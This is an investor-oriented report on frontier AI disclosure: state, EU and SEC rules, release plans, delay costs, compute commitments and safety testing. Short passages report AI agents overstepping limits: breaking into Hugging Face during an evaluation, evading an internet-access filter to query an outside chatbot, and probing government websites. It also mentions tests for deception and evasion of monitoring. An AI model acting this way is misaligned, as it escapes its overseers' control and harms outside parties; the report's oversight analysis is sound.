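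New York's law differs from California's in ways that matter to investors. In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it happened. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, which should settle who counts as a large frontier developer.

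A privately held developer such as OpenAI must name in that statement everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while the threshold for a listed company is 50%. The act excludes contact details from the published list but is unclear on whether the ownership details will be public. The office may also add reporting and publication requirements, including on what companies disclose after an incident, so anyone reusing an old request should recheck New York's rules.

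Illinois goes further. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The framework duty and the independent audits start a year later. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* words the framework duty almost exactly as California does.

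Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

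Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. But a company with a lax framework could still pass the audit, which checks whether the company complied with the act, including by following its own framework. Even state officials get a redacted copy. Companies don't have to hire an auditor until 2028, so investors who want outside checks before then will have to ask for them.

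All three states let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A shareholder could offer the same terms in a request, which would answer many objections about confidentiality.

### The European Union

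The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules require providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

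Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

Under EU rules, companies disclose much more to officials than to the public. A signatory sends the AI Office its full framework and, around the time of release, a report on each model. The report includes the test results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The act itself requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which is more useful to copyright owners than to an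 investor worried about safety.

European officials may also hear about a model before its training ends, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold. The code's incident rules are broader than California's because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured.

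| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident to officials | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
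| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes, so the American fines alone are unlikely to change its behaviour. A fine of three percent of annual revenue at that pace would be about $2 billion, which would matter to shareholders. Investors therefore have more reason to ask about a dispute with the AI Office than about the size of a possible fine in Illinois.

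### Whether the state laws will last

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three measures, none of which is a statute: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July.

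Congress could change these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, though the full text has not been published, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but it is unclear what Congress will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

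A shareholder can guard against this uncertainty by asking the company to keep publishing its framework and test summaries whatever happens to the state laws. This would take little extra work, since the company already produces the documents.

### What the SEC's general rules require

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what companies must put in their filings. None of the three items most relevant here mentions AI.

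Item 105 requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. The SEC discourages companies from listing generic risks that could apply to any business. If the risk factors run past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages, which is a good place to start reading a prospectus like Anthropic's. A company does not have to say how likely each risk is, but it can face legal claims if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, and its parent company, Alphabet, said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could pursue a claim over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

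Item 303 requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. "Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not". Suppose a company's next model exceeds a capability threshold in August tests, and management sees a 40% chance of a delay that would noticeably cut revenue. The company should probably discuss that possibility in its next 10-Q, but it could do so without naming the model or describing the test.

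Item 407(h) requires a company to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting. One paragraph on risk in general can be enough, even if it doesn't mention frontier models. The SEC asks for more on cybersecurity. Item 106 requires the company's annual report to identify any board committee that oversees cyber threats and explain how the committee learns about them. A shareholder could ask the company to disclose which board committee, if any, oversees dangerous model capabilities and how that committee learns about them.

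### The proposal for AI disclosure

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, wants more consistent reporting on AI. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation on AI disclosure by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The draft recommendation would have companies define "artificial intelligence", disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does, and report how they use AI and any material effects, according to PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025).

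Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee complained of a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare. The committee's draft proposed fitting AI disclosure guidance into existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Items 106 and 303, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). The proposal does not bind the SEC, as Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) noted.

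Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, prefers the general test of materiality. He believes investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC advisory committee joins public companies in seeking AI related disclosure guidance*. The general test has advantages over a detailed list of AI disclosures, which could soon be out of date and might burden a retailer with a chatbot as much as a frontier developer. But it leaves each company to decide what is material.

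Shareholders of frontier developers would gain only a little from the proposal, mostly from the part about board oversight. The proposal deals mainly with how companies of all kinds use AI, so it would not make a developer publish its release criteria or test results.

### What is still missing

Companies have already written many of the documents that only officials see, so publishing redacted versions would take little extra work. They can object that they report more frankly when the public will not read the result, which is a fair reason to ask for a summary instead of the original. Investors' requests add the most information where no outsider has a right to regular updates, as with delayed models and accidents too small to meet the legal definitions. The last column below lists what a company may keep private, though some companies disclose part of it voluntarily and outside testers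 may see some of it under contract.

| Subject | Public | Only officials see | The company may keep to itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release plans | Release date and permitted uses, once the model is out; how test results feed into release decisions; delays that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, in general terms | Early notice to the EU of very large models; summaries of risks from internal use | Planned release windows; delay analyses; models it has postponed or cancelled because of tests |
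| Testing | Capability thresholds; summaries of catastrophic-risk tests; extent of outside evaluators' involvement; redacted audits under the Illinois law, which starts them in 2028 | Fuller model reports in the EU | Complete results; how much time and access outside testers had; tests it skipped; results for models it never released |
| Oversight | A general account of the board's role in risk; internal governance described in the framework | Named contacts for regulators; the full framework in the EU | What the board learned before a release; whether it overruled safety staff; employees' internal warnings |
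| Incidents | Anonymised state totals; material cybersecurity incidents; material lawsuits | Reports of critical safety incidents in the US and serious incidents in the EU | Near misses; incidents below the legal thresholds; their causes and costs, and what the company changed afterwards |

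## What to ask about model release plans

Investors have no right to regular updates on release plans, even though a developer's newest models bring in much of its revenue. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to working at the frontier, and that new models drive customers' use of its services. Any safety rule that delays new models therefore costs the developer money.

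Dario Amodei has called for such an interruption. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

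Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It says these releases are consistent with the essay because the slowdown it wants concerns models that could fully automate AI research. It expects developers to be able to train such models soon. This position is coherent, but shareholders still don't know how the company would recognise such a model, whether it would then hold back a release, or how that would affect revenue.

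### The conditions a model must meet

Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, NDTV Profit reported. A safety framework can set capability thresholds and still leave open who makes that call when a test result is close to the line. A request could read:

> Describe the conditions a frontier model must meet before release, who decides whether it has met them, and who may waive them. For each frontier model released in the past year, state whether the company waived or changed any condition, and why. State what would lead the company to withdraw or restrict a model after release.

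The conditions help investors interpret later news. If a company has said that it will not release a model above a certain threshold until new safeguards are ready, investors who learn that its next model has crossed the threshold can infer that the release date depends on when those safeguards are ready. A condition is useful only if a model could fail it, and a statement such as "We release models when we are confident in them" does not rule out any release.

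The request covers withdrawal because risks can remain after testing. Anthropic warned that it may discover some capabilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

### Staged access and timing

Developers can also release a model to some customers and not others. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while Claude Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are two variants of one underlying model. Limiting access this way lets a company earn money from a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities from most users, but it also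 means investors can infer little about sales from the fact that a model has been "released".

> For each frontier model, state which groups of customers have access, how the company vets them, what would widen or narrow their access, and roughly what share of revenue comes from restricted versions.

Stricter vetting can noticeably reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

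Investors would also like to know when the next model is coming. A request for an exact date is a bad idea, even from a shareholder's point of view. Once a company has announced a date, missing it can hurt the share price, so managers have a reason to release on time whatever the tests show. A range of quarters leaves room for a failed test:

Investors can ask a company to give the expected release window for its next major model as a range of at least two quarters, or to state which release conditions the model has yet to meet. Once a model is out, they can ask the company to compare the release date with the window it last planned internally.

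The company can answer the last sentence without making a forecast, because it concerns the past. Over several releases, the answers would show whether the company's plans usually slip and by how much.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A release can also fail for reasons outside the developer's control. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to The Context (2026), a timeline of AI news, the US government issued an export control directive on 13 June, citing national security, that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to disable them for every customer at once.

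An order about foreigners probably cut off Americans too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. To do that, it would have needed to know the nationality of every person using every account, including the foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic has since told investors that it verifies customers differently depending on the sales channel.

The suspension did not stop the company's growth. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. Growth slowed, though, from 145% to 45% a quarter. thezvi attributed the weaker quarter to customers' dislike of several Claude models, Fable's data-retention terms and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and mentioned claims that demand is seasonally low in those months. The suspension may have contributed as well, but quarterly totals cannot show how much. A company could settle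 the matter in a paragraph:

> List each frontier model that the company suspended, withdrew or restricted in the past year. For each, state who required the action, how many days it lasted and the estimated effect on revenue. State whether the company can now cut off one country or group of users without cutting off everyone.

The final sentence may be worth more to shareholders than the rest. If foreign nationals accounted for a third of a model's use, an order like the one in June would eliminate all revenue from the model unless the developer could identify those users, in which case it would keep two-thirds.

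Regulators may also cause delays that take longer to develop. In October the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. The Indian Express reported that the resulting scrutiny could delay launches by forcing the company to change how it tests or releases models.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in two months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

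On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra, its flagship, on 3 September, so the pause delayed the release by a few weeks at most.

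The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Within days, newspapers reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

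The word "pause" covered both a two-week interruption to one kind of training and a much wider halt with no fixed end. Investors could not have priced either from the word alone. OpenAI did well to say it would resume when it was confident, instead of on a set date, but outsiders cannot check whether it has become confident.

Anthropic has had similar interruptions. Its prospectus disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of its weights. It warned that pauses like this could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A month lost at the start of training need not delay the release by a month, because the company can make up time later. It might do so by shortening the safety tests, which is why the request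 asks about later stages:

> For each pause of a week or more in training or using a frontier model, state what stopped, for how long, and what condition allowed it to restart. State whether the company moved the planned release date or shortened any later stage, including safety testing.

### Models at work inside the company

A model may do a great deal of work before any customer can use it. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic does not disclose how much was for its own use alone. California requires no public report on a model that stays inside the company, so shareholders have to ask:

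> State whether the company uses frontier models for internal work before release, how long this usually lasts, and whether the models must meet the same conditions before internal use as before public release. If the conditions differ, explain how.

A company can reasonably set different conditions for internal use and public release, because a few hundred supervised engineers are less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers. But a model with access to the company's own code and computers could do damage that no customer could, so an investor should not accept "it was only internal" as a full answer.

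The most consequential internal use is AI research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Both figures can be accurate, because a model can write most of the code while people decide what to build, but a company could easily choose the more flattering measure. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

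According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Success could shorten both the time between models and the time for checking them. According to CBS News, Anthropic concedes that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

Anthropic's call for a slower pace is about models that could fully automate research, so the 26% figure also roughly indicates how close the company is to the point where it thinks the industry should slow down. A higher figure next year would suggest that productivity has improved, but also that the company may need to slow its releases.

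Investors can ask a company to publish, at least twice a year, the share of its AI research and development work that AI systems lead, using the same definition each time. The company should also state who made the ratings behind that figure, how often people checked them, and whether there is a level of that share at which it would change its pace of training or release.

Anthropic has committed to sharing more data on how it uses models to develop new ones, according to Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*, so most of this should be easy for it to provide. The commitment requested in the last sentence is harder to make because it could one day interrupt the business plan.

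### What a delay would do to revenue

Investors should ask every year what share of revenue comes from models less than six months old. But a high share, like Anthropic's, overstates what a late model would cost, because many customers who switch to the newest model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. A delay analysis estimates this cost directly by calculating what would happen to revenue, cash and debt if a model arrived a stated number of months late. State officials have already asked for such analyses in a letter.

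The following example is illustrative and does not forecast anything. It starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and assumes that revenue would normally grow by 10% a quarter. If the next model is late, revenue stays flat for the length of the delay and then grows at the same rate as before, so the whole path slips. After a delay of *n* quarters, revenue at any later date is lower by:

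shortfall = 1 − 1 / 1.10^*n*

| Delay | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Revenue, year to September 2028 | Revenue, July to September 2028 | Shortfall in that quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $85.8 billion | $125.6 billion | $36.0 billion | – |
| 6 months | $72.4 billion | $103.8 billion | $29.8 billion | 17% |
| 12 months | $67.2 billion | $85.8 billion | $24.6 billion | 32% |
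| 24 months | $67.2 billion | $67.2 billion | $16.8 billion | 53% |

The effect of a release delay on revenue depends as much on the growth rate as on the length of the delay. At 5% growth a quarter, a six-month delay lowers later revenue by 9%. At 45%, Anthropic's growth rate in the third quarter, the same delay lowers it by 52%. Investors therefore learn very little from a company's estimate of this effect unless the company also publishes the growth rate it used.

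The assumption that revenue stays flat could be wrong. Revenue could fall if customers leave for a competitor with a newer model, or grow if they find more uses for the old one, as OpenAI's finance chief expects. The company might also catch up later, which would shrink the shortfall over time.

A share would lose less value than these percentages suggest if a delay postponed costs as well as revenue. If every future cash flow arrived late, then at Damodaran's cost of capital of 9.74%, a share's value would fall by about 5% for a six-month delay, 9% for one year and 17% for two years. However, Anthropic would still have to pay many of its largest costs on schedule.

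### Payments that do not wait

In its amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Observer reported that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to 30 September 2027 and that much of the rest runs through 2045.

In the example, revenue for that year exceeds the payments by $15 billion without a delay and by less than $2 billion with a six-month delay. With a one-year delay, revenue is $3.5 billion less than the payments, before counting salaries. Anthropic would not run out of money, but it would be spending money that investors had provided for growth. At the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

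The strain could be worse later. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. In the second year of the example, revenue would comfortably exceed that amount without a delay, barely exceed it with a six-month delay, and fall short with a longer one. This comparison is rough because the capacity may not all arrive by then and Anthropic can probably cancel some of the five deals.

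Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In a delay of six months or a year, it would already have committed to the chips for its original plan, whereas a two-year delay would leave time to order less. A useful analysis should therefore cover both short and long delays, including what the company would cut in each case. It should also account for other uses of idle chips. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use some of the capacity freed by a training pause to sell more access to its existing models.

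A revenue shortfall can also change the terms of a company's debt, adding costs that a revenue forecast would not show. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, its chip supplier, to cover lease payments. UA.News reported that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued all the notes, the extra interest would be almost $1.7 billion a year. If it misses the conditions, the notes may also convert into shares at 85% of the market price, giving the lender about $118 of shares for every $100 of debt, at the expense of existing shareholders.

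Investors can ask the company to estimate how delays of 6, 12 and 24 months to its next major model would affect revenue, cash and the need for new funding, and to state its main assumptions. They can also ask which computing payments are due regardless of use, which the company could cancel and with how much notice, and which debt terms would change if revenue fell short.

### Why the published totals differ

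Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the first public prospectus, of 26 October, left the overall figure blank. Journalists therefore added up the contracts themselves and counted different things.

The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, which combines $417 billion of agreements with capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026) adds up what all the listed contracts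 could cost, including a SpaceX deal that either side can end early, to get $807 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments were also growing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that a confidential draft Reuters saw in September put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of which was payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel. By the public prospectus, the minimum owed to Microsoft had risen from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and possible spending with SpaceX from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reported, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

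The amended filing is the best source for the total because it gives the company's own most recent figure. For a delay analysis, the amount Anthropic would owe even if it had no use for the computing matters more. It must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of $269.4 billion, largely regardless of use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", the company wrote in the September draft. By contrast, it can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice after their initial periods run out in early 2027. Investors would overstate the danger from a delay if they treated the SpaceX agreements like the other contracts, and would understate it if they counted only next year's payments.

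### What the companies can object to

The most obvious objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests and the method for building a new model should stay private. But most of the conditions for release can be public, since large developers already have to publish much of this information in their safety frameworks. If the company still objects, the investor can accept redactions, which the state laws also allow, or skip the technical details and ask only who makes release decisions, who can overrule those decisions and how often that happened last year.

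Companies also fear being sued over forecasts. The legal protection for forward-looking statements addresses much of this concern, but missing a release window can still bring bad publicity and pressure to hurry. Investors can make a narrower request by asking for release conditions instead of dates. A statement such as "We will not release the next model until outside evaluators have finished their tests" gives investors some idea of the order of events without committing the company to a month. For a delay analysis, the company can give percentages based on stated assumptions and state that it is not predicting a delay.

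A company may reasonably refuse to publish even percentages. If it announced that a year's delay would leave it short of cash, lenders might immediately charge it more, and competitors would know how long they had to outlast it. An investor could then ask whether the company has analysed delays of 6, 12 and 24 months, whether the board has seen the results, and whether any of those delays would require new funding. Yes-or-no answers would reveal much less than the full analysis, but they would show whether the directors had considered a delay before approving the computing contracts. Alphabet or Microsoft could answer for its AI business as a whole, since one late model matters less to a diversified group.

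Release plans could help competitors more directly. A rival that knew when the next Claude was coming could launch its own model a week earlier or cut its prices. This is a real danger in a market where customers switch easily and, as Yeni Şafak reported, none of the leading paid models has stayed ahead for long. It is a good reason to give only a wide release window, but a weak reason to withhold past delays. Rivals would learn little about the next launch from a list of delays from more than six months ago, but shareholders would learn how the company behaves when a safety test and a sales target conflict.

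The antitrust objection is newer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face accusations of slowing AI progress, as Business Today noted, and an antitrust suit alleges that they coordinated the slowdown. American law generally lets a company decide on its own to release less, but competitors that agree to do so may break the law, whatever their motive. Amodei called for coordination in his essay, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Supporting an essay is very different from agreeing to hold back products, but a cautious lawyer might worry that published release windows would look like signals to competitors.

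An investor can meet this objection by asking only about conditions the company sets for itself, and about past delays instead of planned ones. This narrower request leaves out some relevant information, because Anthropic's position on slowing down depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic could at least say, without discussing any competitor's plans, whether a competitor's release could lead it to loosen its own conditions.

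Investors with stakes in several developers might also help arrange the kind of coordination the suit alleges if they urge the companies to slow down together or pass one company's private answers to another. Asking each company separately to publish its own release conditions carries much less of that risk.

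## What to ask about safety testing and safety commitments

Investors can learn little from a promise to release a model once it passes its safety tests unless they know what the tests measure, who ran them and what counts as a pass. Developers explain part of this in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They publish each model's test results alongside it in a system card. A company can follow its framework and publish a system card but still run weak tests, set a lenient pass mark or change its rules, so investors need to ask about those choices as well as the results.

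### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

A framework starts from a way a model could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known virus. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes realistic. It uses substitute tests, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed, because asking novices to make viruses would be unsafe. It then picks a score on these tests that would count as a warning. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters on what users can obtain and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

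OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. A Critical result can therefore interrupt research as well as sales, as it did in August, when OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra.

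METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers they most often covered were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine companies had conditions for halting a release. Eight had conditions for halting development, and Amazon and xAI were among the four that did not. METR also found no testing schedule from xAI and no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Shareholders of Amazon and SpaceX could ask about these gaps first, after checking whether newer versions of the frameworks have closed them.

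### Eight things to ask about each model

> For each frontier model that the company released or widely used internally in the past year, state:
>
> - which dangers the company tested for, and which in its safety framework it did not test for;
> - which version it tested, and whether the safeguards were on;
> - when the main tests began and ended, when wide internal use began, and when the company released the model;
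> - how hard the testers tried to draw out each dangerous ability;
> - who outside the company tested the model, for how many days, with what access, and what they were free to publish;
> - each result, next to the threshold for that danger;
> - any exception to the safety framework, who granted it and why;
> - what share of the company's staff and computing went to safety.

The list of dangers a company tests for matters because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company, under its own policy, tested the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, as METR's comparison shows.

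The version tested matters because developers may sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model, and Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can do with the model, while testing with them off shows what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

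Developers also rely on tests of earlier models when assessing new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This approach saves effort and is often sensible, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. Investors should ask which earlier results an assessment depends on.

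The release date is often too late for a first test, because by then hundreds of engineers may have been giving the model access to the company's code for months. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

A low score may mean that the testers did not try hard enough. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that testers in a 24-hour, $10,000 study let the model sit idle for eight hours, which no competent user would do. A company can address this by disclosing the time, tools and computing power each test allowed, and whether anyone retried a failed attempt with better instructions.

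An exception may be justified, since a threshold written a year ago may no longer make sense, but investors need to know who can grant one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes a process at Anthropic in which several teams review the results and the chief executive then decides.

### The list applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is unusually detailed. The table compares it with the eight items.

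| Item | What OpenAI discloses | What the chapters on testing leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, deception, evasion of monitoring | Separate scores for chemical weapons |
| Version | Several, including a near-final one and, for some biology tests, one trained not to refuse | How the released model differed from the tested ones |
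| Timing | One outside group had three days; new alignment tests came before wider internal use | Dates of most tests and of first internal use |
| Effort | Up to 64 AI subagents working together in one test; results are a "lower bound" on ability | Any estimate of how far the scores fall short of full ability |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | Who paid them, how long most of them had, what they were free to publish |
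| Result and threshold | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement | A figure, in the text, for the self-improvement threshold |
| Exceptions | An internal advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided | Whether anyone objected or waived a condition |
| Staff and computing | One part of the attack testing took about 200,000 chip-hours | Safety's share of either |

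According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night before its 7 August announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Readers can work out that four weeks passed between that conclusion and the release, but not how long Astra had been in use inside the company before then. OpenAI gave a group of testers first access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, as it had explained in *Path to Astra*.

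The evidence of Astra's cyber capability is strong. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with experts supervising but giving no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. In tests by Irregular, a security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An investor who saw only Irregular's results might have thought Astra fell short of the Critical level.

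The biology results show how much a score can depend on how a company counts refusals. One test has 60 questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a warning level of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice, but a less careful company could have published the lower one and said the model had passed.

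Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four biology tests for the High level, but on none of the four for the Critical level. Its closest Critical result was 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI calls the 0.600 warning level preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the other three, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. If a future model scores 0.61, shareholders should check whether the threshold is still 0.600.

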